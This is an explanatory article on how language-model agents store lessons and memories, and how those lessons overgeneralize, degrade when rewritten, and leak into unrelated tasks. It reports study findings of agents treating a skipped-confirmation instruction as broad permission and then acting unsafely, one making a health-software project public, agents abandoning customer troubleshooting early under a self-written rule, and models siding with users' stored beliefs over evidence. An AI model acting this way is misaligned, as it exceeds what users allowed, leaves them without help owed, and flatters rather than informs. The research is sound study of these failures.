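Many agents store a written lesson from each episode, alongside the raw record or in place of it. The language model that writes the lesson has to decide what caused the outcome, what to do next time and which situations the advice covers. A single episode often can't settle these questions, so the model has to guess, and the lesson may not show which parts are guesses.

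### Lessons for another try at the same task

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the written self-critique that many later systems build on. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a language model reads the attempt and the score, then writes what went wrong and what to do differently. The agent tries the same task again with its latest reflections, usually one to three, in view.

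The hard part is working out which of many actions caused the result, which reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment. A failure signal doesn't show where the attempt went wrong, so the model has to infer it.

Reflection worked well in these experiments. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated tries, while an agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On questions that required combining several documents, reflecting improved accuracy by 8 percentage points more than keeping the latest attempt in context.

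Reflexion gives an agent little opportunity to overgeneralize, because each reflection applies only to the task that produced it. A note that the mug is not in the first drawer stays true when the simulation resets to the same starting state. Later systems carry lessons over to different tasks, where the same note may well be false.

One episode is a poor basis for a general rule because many rules fit it. Suppose an action works exactly when certain features of the situation are present. If it succeeds once in a situation with five noticeable features, 2⁵ = 32 rules fit the evidence, ranging from "it always works" to "it works only when all five are present". A second success with only three of those features leaves 8 rules, and a failure with only two of the three leaves 4. An agent that writes its rule after the first success must choose among all 32 based on what it already believes about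 the task.

### Guessing the cause

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how often this process goes wrong. Their agents started with no stored experience, worked on tasks that the same model had already failed three times, and updated their memory only after further failures. The agents saw error messages while working, but not the official verdict on each attempt.

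Three annotators then compared the stored lessons with the attempts they came from. The table shows how often they found each type of error across eleven combinations of model, memory system and benchmark. One update could contain several errors.

| Error | Share of updates |
|---|---|
| Credits a step that contributed to the failure | 20–44% |
| Misses the real cause or blames something else | 25–53% |
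| Drops a condition or overstates how certain the lesson is | 20–35% |
| Gives an instruction likely to cause more failures | 23–43% |

With the same memory system, the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had lower error rates than Qwen3.5-27B in 10 of 12 comparisons. Its rates were still between 20% and 39%.

In one ALFWorld task, an agent had 30 steps to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It used 20 of them searching ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. The resulting lesson described the search as a success and advised future agents to check every container of one type before trying another type.

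Hiding the verdict probably caused some of these errors, since an agent that doesn't know it failed may treat its actions as a good example. The rates therefore describe an unusually hard setting. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents the verdicts, performance on new tasks improved only to a limited extent.

An agent can also record a lesson that attributes an outcome to an irrelevant feature. In Poisoner, a Learn2Play Bench game, the player has to find dishes that a king will accept, and the menu changes between playthroughs. Li and colleagues describe an agent running on GPT-5 Mini whose notes contained a policy of always serving the dish at the same position on the menu. The agent followed this policy throughout three of the first five playthroughs, although the king accepted some dishes at that position and rejected others.

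### Dropping the conditions

An agent can diagnose an error correctly and still store a bad rule. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent tried to start a new search from a results page and got an error. It then clicked the button to return to the search page, which worked. The agent correctly concluded that it had to go back before starting a new search, but it stored a rule that it must go back whenever it was on a results page. An agent that followed this rule literally could never open a product, so it could never buy one.

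Models also drop conditions when they record simple instructions. Liang and colleagues rated the notes that five models wrote after a user told them to stop asking for confirmation during a minor coding chore. The five-level scale ran from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes, 93.0% were broader than the instruction, by an average of about two levels. When the user instead asked the agent to prioritize speed, only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the current task.

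The breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often an agent later acted unsafely, so checking only the wording of stored notes could miss some of the dangerous ones.

The clearest case of a rule drawn from one episode comes from Zhao and colleagues' customer-service tasks. A customer could not find a phone setting, and the agent failed to solve the problem, leaving two possible repairs untried. It then stored a general rule that if three differently worded explanations fail, it should stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer to a human. Nothing in that conversation showed that three was the right number, or that those repairs would not have worked.

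Two later conversations went wrong after the agent cited this rule. In one, the customer asked for step-by-step instructions, and the agent had just planned to give them when it transferred the customer instead, with six required actions still undone. In the other, the agent repeatedly asked the customer to find a menu option called "run_speed_test", which was a diagnostic tool's internal name and did not appear on the phone. The agent then treated the customer's confusion as grounds for a transfer. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun either conversation without the lesson, so we don't know whether the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

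Removing the incorrect lessons did not solve the problem. In five tests, Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct. Agents did modestly better when they retried the original tasks, but in four of the tests their final performance on new tasks was no better than without lessons. Many of the correct lessons were too specific to the steps and conditions of the original task to help elsewhere.

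A lesson can be too narrow to be useful or too broad to be safe, and the right scope is hard to judge from only the episode it came from. *When Should Agents Remember?* describes one remedy, finding the cases where a useful lesson does harm and adding a condition that excludes them.

Learning from successes helped agents more with new tasks than learning from failures did. A successful attempt contains a complete sequence of actions that works, while a failed one may show only that something in it was wrong. But the successes and failures also came from different tasks, because the successes came from tasks that the model had already solved three times.

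### Rewriting lessons again and again

Agents that keep learning often revise their old lessons as new episodes arrive. When a revision combines stored episodes or lessons into fewer, more general ones, it is called *consolidation*. Consolidation can correct a rule drawn from one case, but it can also make the rule worse.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports a test on 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without any memory. Each puzzle requires finding the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The model worked through the same puzzles with the correct solutions in view, updating its written lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

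The paper's text reports the accuracy after repeated updates as 54%, while its chart shows 52.6%. The abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the share of puzzles that GPT-5.4 failed.

Ten repetitions on a larger set of 33 puzzles confirmed the decline. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The experimenters chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, which inflates the first figure, but that selection doesn't explain the fall between the first and tenth rounds.

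The experiments point to three ways consolidation goes wrong. The first is *misgrouping*, where the model combines episodes that don't belong together. One lesson for puzzles about objects inside a frame also included steps for matching shapes and copying a marker's colour, which came from two other types of puzzle. When the model could choose what to keep, it eventually collected examples of all six puzzle types separately, but this took 568 examples.

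In *interference*, a lesson loses its conditions and misleads the agent on related tasks, such as the advice to look for a heat source in any state-change task. The experimenters gave an agent 15 ScienceWorld tasks in sequence and compared lessons written from the current task alone with lessons consolidated from every task so far. Based on a language model's labels, the cumulative memory accumulated over-general lessons at about five times the rate of the current-task memory, and useless ones at about 20 times the rate. The agent also scored 203 points lower with the cumulative memory.

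The third problem is overfitting to a narrow set of examples. When all the puzzles used the same strategy, the agent still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

Repeated rewriting can also make a lesson too vague to use. The project page for *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* gives the example of a lesson for puzzles in which the solver recolours the largest object. The first version mentioned size, but by round 50 the lesson was only to find the objects with the highest value of some unspecified numeric attribute. The proposed explanation is that each rewrite favours text that sounds like a plausible lesson, so unusual but essential details tend to disappear.

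Another experiment separated the sources of the damage by varying the restrictions on how GPT-5.4 could update its memory as it processed ARC-AGI puzzles one at a time.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, without rewriting any | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
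| Kept the raw episodes | 76.6% |

When GPT-5.4 could not see its earlier lessons, it had to write each new one from a single puzzle, which is the simplest form of turning one case into a rule. This lowered accuracy by only 6.6 points compared with keeping the raw episodes. Letting earlier lessons influence new ones lowered it by another 20 points, so most of the loss in this experiment came from lessons building on other lessons.

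The decline also occurs in more capable agents, although it doesn't always cancel the benefit of memory. The experimenters gave coding agents full control over what they stored and deleted. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%.

Rewriting can also erase a useful warning, so that a failure has too little influence on an agent rather than too much. *AMBER* (2026) compares web agents that rewrite their notes as they work with agents that only add to them. After the environment rejected an action, the rewritten notes still contained that feedback two steps later in 25.6% of runs, and five steps later in 0.8%. The agents that rewrote their notes repeated each rejected action an average of 1.95 times, compared with 1.29 for those that only added to them.

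### Are raw episodes better than lessons?

If summarizing loses information, an agent might do better by keeping the episodes themselves. The ARC-AGI experiments tested this by letting some agents choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate each episode. These agents mostly kept raw episodes and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time. Agents that could keep or delete episodes but not consolidate them into lessons did at least as well as those with a free choice. When agents could read only their lessons, their accuracy fell to about that of agents without memory.

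Stored attempts also outperformed written lessons outside puzzles. *Useful Memories Become Faulty* compared stored attempts with four ways of writing lessons on ALFWorld and AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Putting all the stored attempts in context gave better results than the lessons in 25 of 28 comparisons. On ALFWorld, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with the stored attempts and between 58% and 85% with lessons.

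Deleting a single bad lesson from an agent's WebShop memory improved its success rate, because the lesson had encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying something.

Results on Learn2Play Bench are more mixed. Li and colleagues compared several memory methods, using the same underlying model in each comparison. In the table, "full histories" means the agent keeps complete records of earlier playthroughs, dropping the oldest only when they no longer fit. Peak and mean scores are percentages of a reference score for each game. Gain is the difference between late and early playthroughs, and slope is the average change per playthrough.

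| Model | Method | Peak | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Full histories | 63.3 | 48.0 | 16.9 | 4.69 |
| Kimi K3 | EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | 1.8 | 1.01 |
| Kimi K3 | Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | 14.8 | 3.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full histories | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | EvoTest | 66.1 | 51.3 | 9.4 | 2.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Reflexion | 64.8 | 48.8 | 11.6 | 2.93 |

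With Kimi K3, full histories led on all four measures, tying with EvoTest on the mean score. With Claude Opus 5, they led on none, and both EvoTest and Reflexion had higher peak and mean scores. With GPT-5 Mini, full histories had the best mean score and Reflexion had the best peak. Each method had only three trials per game, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues argue that raw histories help because the agent can return to the evidence when an earlier conclusion proves wrong. The ban on untested fusions in GemForge shows how a lesson can keep an agent from doing so. But the results with Claude Opus 5 suggest that, for some models, having the main points already worked out is worth that risk.

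The best results with both Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 came from agents with more freedom. OpenCode, a program for running coding agents, lets the model decide when to review earlier feedback, do calculations or check a plan. It reached a peak score of 74.5 and a mean of 53.8 with Claude Opus 5. It did badly with GPT-5 Mini, peaking at 34.0, so this freedom seems to help only models that can use it well.

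Raw records don't prevent overgeneralization either. In Liang and colleagues' experiments on skipping confirmation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never took the unsafe action when they had no memory. When their memory held only the transcript of the earlier chore, they took it in 10–60% of trials, depending on the model and the type of task.

Notes usually led to unsafe actions more often than transcripts did, and 4 to 20 times as often when the task involved a single item. But when the agent had to carry out a batch of reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either kind of memory.

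### How an error can outlive its rule

Deleting a faulty rule may not remove the error, because the agent's records also include what it did while following that rule. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use *error reproduction* for a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes an attempt, the agent stores that attempt, and a model derives the same rule from it.

The three-explanations rule could come back this way even after someone deleted it. An agent that had followed the rule would have filled its memory with conversations that end in a transfer after the third explanation. A model looking for patterns in those records could easily identify this as the normal procedure.

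Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records behind a new lesson include an attempt made with a faulty lesson in view, α the chance that the new lesson is then faulty, and η the chance that the agent stores that faulty lesson. The probability of all three is q × α × η. If these chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, 13.5% of newly written lessons enter memory as faulty lessons derived from earlier faulty ones. Deleting the original lesson doesn't change the old records, so q stays above zero as long as the agent draws on them.

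The direct evidence for this cycle is still weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often when they retrieved it than when they didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents would tend to fail when they retrieved lessons about those tasks, whether or not the lessons were wrong.

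Their proposed design, *Anti-Persistence*, stores attempts and outcomes but never stores lessons. It handles each new task in four steps.

1. The agent looks up similar past tasks and checks which way of using memory worked best on them. It can read the raw records, extract useful actions from successes, write a broader strategy from successes, or write warnings from failures.
2. It chooses the option with the best record, after a small penalty for any extra call to the language model. Like UCB, the selection rule also adds a bonus for options with few trials.
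3. It retrieves suitable records, usually up to five, and writes any guidance specifically for the current task.
4. After the task, it stores the attempt and the outcome, and discards the guidance.

Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three models. It averaged 59.9% success on new tasks, compared with 53.5% for an agent that stored only raw attempts, 49.0% for one that stored only lessons and 49.3% for one that stored both. Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Adding lessons to stored raw attempts lowered success in seven of the nine combinations.

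These comparisons change several things at once, but another test focused on storage. In both versions, the agent wrote guidance for the current task, but only one kept it for later. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four settings. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 54.7% for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

Storing guidance clearly did harm here, but error reproduction may not be why. An agent can also apply a stored lesson to the wrong task without first producing a new copy of the error. Stored lessons also take up context space that other records could use.

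The number of retrieved attempts also affected performance. When Qwen3-Coder-Next could retrieve only one attempt instead of five, its success fell from 96.0% to 86.0% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 46.0% on WebShop. Relying too heavily on a single example could explain the drop, but so could having less useful information. Retrieving ten attempts was also worse than retrieving five.

*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) supports keeping full records while giving the agent something shorter to read. The agent receives an account of a past attempt written for its current task, including which details it needs to look up again. This raised success to 62.3% and used 48.9% fewer tokens during the task than showing the agent the full record of the same attempt.

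Anti-Persistence prevents agents from reusing a faulty lesson directly, but errors can still reach later tasks through stored attempts. If temporary guidance leads the agent to make a mistake, the agent still stores the attempt that contains it. Guidance written from that attempt for a later task may then repeat the mistake.

Discarding every lesson also loses the good ones. In a separate test on 30 AppWorld tasks, correct instructions raised success from 23% to 40%, while incorrect ones lowered it to 20%. Yet success on WebShop fell from 56.0% to 44.0% when Wang and colleagues added a fixed set of lessons approved by GPT-5.5 to Anti-Persistence.

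## Why do memories affect tasks they have nothing to do with?

An agent can misapply a memory even when the memory is accurate and carefully worded. In an example from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, an assistant has a memory that its user likes to skim novels. When the user asks it to merge changes into a large product catalogue, it sets the checking mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive", even though how someone reads novels is no evidence about how carefully to check a catalogue.

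Most experiments on this problem use stored preferences, such as a liking for speed, and some use facts or beliefs. Very few use the record of a single episode, such as a payment that went wrong. A preference is already a general statement, but an agent with a record of one event has to generalize from it before misapplying it elsewhere. Most of these experiments, like the results in *The Memory Trap*, therefore don't show how much influence one striking event has.

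### Preferences that change tool settings

The tool-drift experiment used 105 workplace tasks in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In each task, an agent had to call one software tool and choose its settings. The agent had five or six memories about the user's private life, all reflecting one of five traits: impatience, frugality, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk or self-reliance. In the control conditions, the agent had either neutral memories of similar length and detail or no memories.

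The main measure was the *degradation rate*, the share of important settings that changed from their no-memory value to a worse one. Across eight models, it ranged from 0.38 (Llama-3.3-70B) to 0.83 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) with trait memories, and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones.

These rates describe a worst case, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and memories and then revised them over several attempts to make GPT-5.2 choose worse settings. The experimenters kept the attempt with the strongest effect, after checking that it was realistic. The results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. But the problem isn't specific to GPT-5.2, since six of the other seven models had higher rates.

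Opus could also see each tool's options when it wrote the memories, so it could reuse their words. To prevent this, the experimenters gave each task the memories from another task about the same trait, and checked that these memories shared no words with the new request or the tool's options. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. Shared words therefore accounted for more than half of the effect in GPT-5.4, but not all of it in either model.

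In another test, a simulated user mentioned the trait in casual conversation, and one of three widely used memory frameworks selected what to store and retrieve. The table shows the degradation rates, with the rates for neutral memories in brackets.

| How the memories reached the model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in the prompt | 0.50 (0.07) | 0.80 (0.06) |
| Mem0 | 0.35 (0.09) | 0.71 (0.11) |
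| MemPalace | 0.41 (0.06) | 0.73 (0.08) |
| SimpleMem | 0.41 (0.05) | 0.72 (0.04) |

The frameworks often dropped the personal setting and stored the preference as a general instruction. But both models had even higher rates when the prompt contained the original memories with that setting intact, so the problem doesn't require any loss of context.

On the 21 impatience tasks, the experimenters also varied how many of the memories reflected the trait and filled the rest of each set with neutral ones. Gemini's rate was 0.07 with no trait memories, 0.88 when they made up a quarter of the set and 0.89 when they made up all of it. GPT-5.4's rate rose gradually to 0.31. A quarter of five or six memories is only one or two, so very few can be enough for Gemini. The experiment doesn't establish that one is enough, because it didn't test a single memory on its own.

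Weak evidence suggests that one-off events matter less than habits. The experimenters advised the simulated user to describe habits, on the grounds that a framework would reduce a single event to something like "User once forgot a toothbrush on a trip to Lisbon", which would not affect later tool settings. They wrote this advice after early conversations failed to produce the effect, but they didn't run a controlled comparison. A serious failure might also have more influence than a forgotten toothbrush, especially if the agent keeps a lesson from it permanently in context.

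Many real tools have settings that could be vulnerable. A language model scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608, mostly because their options used everyday words that matched a trait. The experimenters tried to produce the effect in copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, the agent changed a code project containing regulated health software from private to public. Agents also rarely checked with the user first, even when they were free to ask a question instead of calling the tool. Six of seven models asked in 1–11% of trials, and Kimi K2.5 asked in 32%.

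### What happens inside the model

The experimenters looked for the cause in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They wrote out each tool call up to an important setting, so that the model produced the setting next.

First, they told the model to be impatient in all its tool calls, then told it to be the opposite, and recorded the activations each time. The difference between the two averages is a *steering vector*, v, which points from patient to impatient behaviour. They made one for each trait. Then they removed the instructions and measured how far memories alone moved the activations in that direction:

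π = (a_memory − a_none) · v / ‖v‖

Here a_memory and a_none are the activations with and without memories. For all five traits, trait memories moved the activations further than neutral memories did, and the gap widened in later layers. A memory about skimming novels therefore has some of the same internal effect as an instruction to hurry.

To test whether this movement affects the choice of setting, the experimenters took 66 tasks in which trait memories had made a setting worse and pushed the activations the opposite way. This restored the correct setting in 49 of them. They calculated each task's vector from the other tasks, so the result isn't an artefact of fitting the vector to the answer. The experiment shows that movement along this direction can control the setting, but it is weaker evidence that memories make settings worse this way, because pushing a model towards patience might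 correct a hasty setting whatever caused it.

They also measured *attention*, which determines how much the model draws on each part of its input when producing the next word. With trait memories, the model paid more attention to the memories and less to the user's request and the description of the tool. Memories that shared words with the setting drew the most attention. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the excess degradation from 0.33 to 0.24, so shared words explain a little over a quarter of it in this model.

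### Irrelevant preferences in conversation

People are much better than language models at recognizing when a preference doesn't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. In the paper's test, people and models saw a request with one stored preference and decided whether an assistant should ignore the preference, include some suggestions based on it or base the whole answer on it.

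When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. Guessing at random would give 33%. The models scored this low even though their prompt included an instruction to judge whether the preference applied.

Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, was worst of all. These results don't establish their conclusion that more capable models do worse. Adding more preferences made the task harder. When the prompt contained three to eight irrelevant preferences, people rejected all of them 75% of the time, while GPT-5 never did.

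This test shows that one stored preference can be enough to mislead a model. The models made the same mistake when they wrote full answers instead of classifying preferences. They rarely left out a relevant preference but often used an irrelevant one.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants with much longer histories. Its 1,700 questions were based on the past conversations of 20 people. For example, a user who often discusses cooking might ask about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Adding a memory system lowered a model's overall score by 26.2–61.1%, depending on the model and the system.

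On the unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a system that summarizes memories and builds a profile of the user. An assistant with no memories has nothing personal to bring up, so its near-perfect score is unsurprising. The differences between memory systems are more informative, and more elaborate systems generally did worse. The overall drop reflects more than irrelevant memories, since about half of the questions test whether an assistant gives repetitive answers about the user's interests.

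Part of the problem was that the systems retrieved memories even when none resembled the question. Stricter retrieval would not be enough, though, because some questions only sounded as if they concerned the user's interests, and the memories retrieved for them were often very similar to the questions. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave each word fragment in the memories, on average, over twice as much attention as each one in the question. This is consistent with the analysis of tool settings, although attention alone doesn't show that a memory changed the answer.

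The largest comparison, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models for *cross-domain leakage*, in which a memory from one part of a user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another. The median failure rate was 53%, and individual models ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering. Swapping in memories from unrelated test cases reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 12, so the content of the memories matters, not just their presence.

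These rates also overstate how often a typical conversation would go wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They gave each model three attempts per case and counted a failure if any answer was bad. If a model fails 53% of cases by this measure, as few as 22% of its individual answers could be bad.

### Beliefs that count as evidence

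Memories can also make a model less accurate through *memory-induced sycophancy*, in which it favours the user's stored beliefs over the evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with questions that called for an objective answer rather than agreement. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of cases. Turning memory off reduced failures substantially. However, the search for difficult cases and the three attempts inflate these rates too.

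*MemSyco-Bench* tests the effect of a single memory more clearly. The experimenters asked factual questions without any memory, then asked them again after a memory that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 56.1% of questions correctly without the memory and 40.2% with it. One remembered belief can change a model's answer, but these memories concerned the same subject as the question. The model's mistake was to treat them as good evidence, not to bring in an unrelated topic.

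The benchmark also tests whether agents respect the scope of a preference. A user may generally like concise writing but ask for a team report that has to be detailed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 79% of such tasks right with the full conversation history in its prompt, but only 28% with Mem0. The share of answers that wrongly followed the preference rose only from 17% to 21%, so overgeneralization explains little of this drop. Mem0 may instead have failed to supply details the tasks needed.

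Better retrieval would not fix all of these errors. With the smaller model Qwen3-8B and three of the memory systems, 61–62% of errors across the benchmark occurred after the system had retrieved the memory it needed.

### The cost of ignoring memories

An assistant could avoid all of these mistakes by ignoring its memories, but it would then be less useful. A user who has told an assistant about an allergy shouldn't have to repeat it in every request for a recipe. To measure this loss of usefulness, Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases in which a good answer depends on a stored memory.

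They then tried to block irrelevant memories by supplying only those whose similarity to the question passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut average leakage from 50% to 0%, but it raised the failure rate on cases that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. Having another language model choose the memories cut leakage less, from 50% to 31%, but raised failures to use a needed memory only from 19% to 27%.

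Instructions have similar drawbacks. In *MemSyco-Bench*, telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate raised its accuracy by 31.6 percentage points when a memory conflicted with evidence and the full conversation was in the prompt. But the same instruction lowered accuracy by 13–21 points on requests that called for personalization. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10–28 points, so a model asked to reconsider its answer may not reconsider the memory behind it.

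In the tool-drift experiment, an instruction to ignore irrelevant memories lowered GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every trait memory, but those tasks had a clean division between private life and work. In 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. Relevance can be indirect. For example, knowing that a user follows Peter Singer's ethics helps with planning meals because it suggests they are vegetarian.

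An assistant can ignore irrelevant memories without neglecting useful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked irrelevant memories in 18% of Pulipaka and colleagues' cases and failed to use a needed memory in only 2%. GPT-4o leaked slightly less, at 13%, but failed to use needed memories in 53%. Across the 18 models, the two failure rates were only weakly correlated.

The wording of a request can help an assistant decide whether a preference applies. Feng and colleagues built a method on this idea, using a form of Bayes' rule:

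P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Here i is what the user wants, q is the request and m is the memory. Suppose that memory alone suggests a 60% chance that the user wants rhythmic music and a 40% chance that they want something calm. Someone who wanted rhythmic music would probably mention it, so they might make a plain request for sleep audio only 5% of the time. Someone who wanted calm audio might make that plain request 50% of the time. After a plain request, the probability that the user wants rhythmic music falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.20), or about 13%.

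The method approximates this calculation by ranking possible intentions on each of the two factors and choosing the one with the best combined rank. On requests with several stored preferences, it raised the share in which the assistant handled every preference correctly from 1.3% to 24.0%, and on failures collected from a commercial assistant, from 48.2% to 73.4%. Simply reminding the model to judge relevance lowered the share to 12.6%.

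### Grouping memories by subject

A less drastic approach keeps all the memories in the prompt but organizes them. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, had a language model sort each user's memories under headings such as health, employment and finance. In the most successful version, the model could add new headings when several memories didn't fit the existing ones.

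They compared this format with an ordinary list on Pulipaka and colleagues' cases. Headings lowered leakage for all seven models, by an average of 8.8 percentage points from 56.2% with the list. Failures to use a needed memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. By contrast, removing memories below a similarity threshold of 0.5 lowered leakage to 24.4% but raised those failures to 71.3%.

Headings are therefore an easy improvement, but they don't prevent most of the leakage. They also barely affected sycophancy, which stayed at around 95%. A likely reason is that a heading can show which part of someone's life a belief concerns, but not whether the belief is true. Hannoon and colleagues found that grouping worked best when each memory clearly belonged to one subject. No user in the test had more than 16 memories, so it is unclear how well the method would work with hundreds.

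### Learning when people want memories used

Whether an assistant should use a memory also depends partly on what the user wants. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on nine of the person's memories, and the other used none. These memories could include events from the past month as well as preferences and facts, but the results don't separate these types.

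With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and rated the rest about equal. When the assistant used memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, the figures were 43.3% and 40.6%. When it used them as much as possible, they were 34.6% and 49.3%. With ordinary instructions, people tended to prefer the answers with memories from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.2, but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

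These figures show that making an answer more personal can make it worse for the user. They don't measure how useful memory is in most conversations, because the experimenters chose pairs in which memories had changed the answer substantially.

Automatic judges chose memory-based answers more often than people did. Among pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the memory-based answer 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67.2% of the time, and an existing *reward model*, a program that scores answers and can be used to train assistants, chose it 81.1% of the time. An assistant trained on such scores might learn to use memories more than people want. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* similarly suggests that training rewards personalization and rarely penalizes its misuse, but neither paper tested this by training an assistant.

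The experimenters then built a reward model from people's own choices. A language model scored each pair of answers on about a dozen features, and a logistic regression learned how to weight each one. The reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people whose choices it had not learned from, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 as a judge. People who repeated the task three days later chose the same side in only 73.9% of cases where they had first shown a strong preference, so there may be little room to improve.

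Memory features helped predict preferences, but presentation mattered more. The largest weights were for more headings (0.65) and greater length (0.57), ahead of the memories' relevance to the question (0.39). Unwarranted assumptions about the user had a weight of −0.20. The model predicted 62.5% of preferences using only the memory features and 67.0% using only the other features. An assistant trained to maximize this score might therefore learn to write longer answers with more headings before it learned to leave out irrelevant memories.

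## Can lessons be tested and limited before they are used?

Anti-Persistence guards against bad lessons by discarding every lesson after use. Other designs keep lessons but test them before storing them, attach conditions or evidence to them, or show them to the agent only when they seem to apply.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

*When Should Agents Remember?* bases its finding that broad lessons do more harm on a diagnostic study. After each episode, an agent wrote a lesson in its own words. The experimenters measured each lesson's effect on variations of the original task, new tasks that called for the same behaviour, boundary cases, and tasks already solved. They also rated how clearly each lesson stated when it applied.

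Many lessons helped with new tasks of the same kind but did harm on boundary cases. Keeping only the lessons that improved the original task didn't solve this, because errors still accumulated as the agent stored more lessons. The ratings alone show only a correlation between breadth and harm, since broad lessons might come from episodes that are harder to interpret. But adding a condition to some harmful lessons could reduce the harm and keep the benefit, which suggests that breadth itself was part of the cause.

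The paper's remedy, *Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution* (FGSE), turns each lesson into a hypothesis with four parts: a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a verifier (a program that scores the result). In one hypothesis, the precondition is that a user asks to book a round trip and gives both dates. The change in behaviour is that the agent selects the round-trip option and fills in both dates, and the expected effect is that the booking database ends up with two valid flights.

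The system adds the hypothesis to the agent temporarily and measures its effect on three sets of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

1. On 8 *target tasks*, which match the precondition but differ from the original episode, the average score must rise by at least 0.03.
2. On 16 *boundary tests*, designed to expose overgeneralization, the hypothesis may fail at most 5%. It fails a test if it lowers the score at all or if its expected effect doesn't occur.
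3. On 16 tasks that the agent has already solved, the average loss must be at most 0.01.

The system stores the lesson only if it meets all three requirements. Even one failure in the 16 boundary tests is a failure rate of 6.25%, which is too high, so a lesson has to pass all 16.

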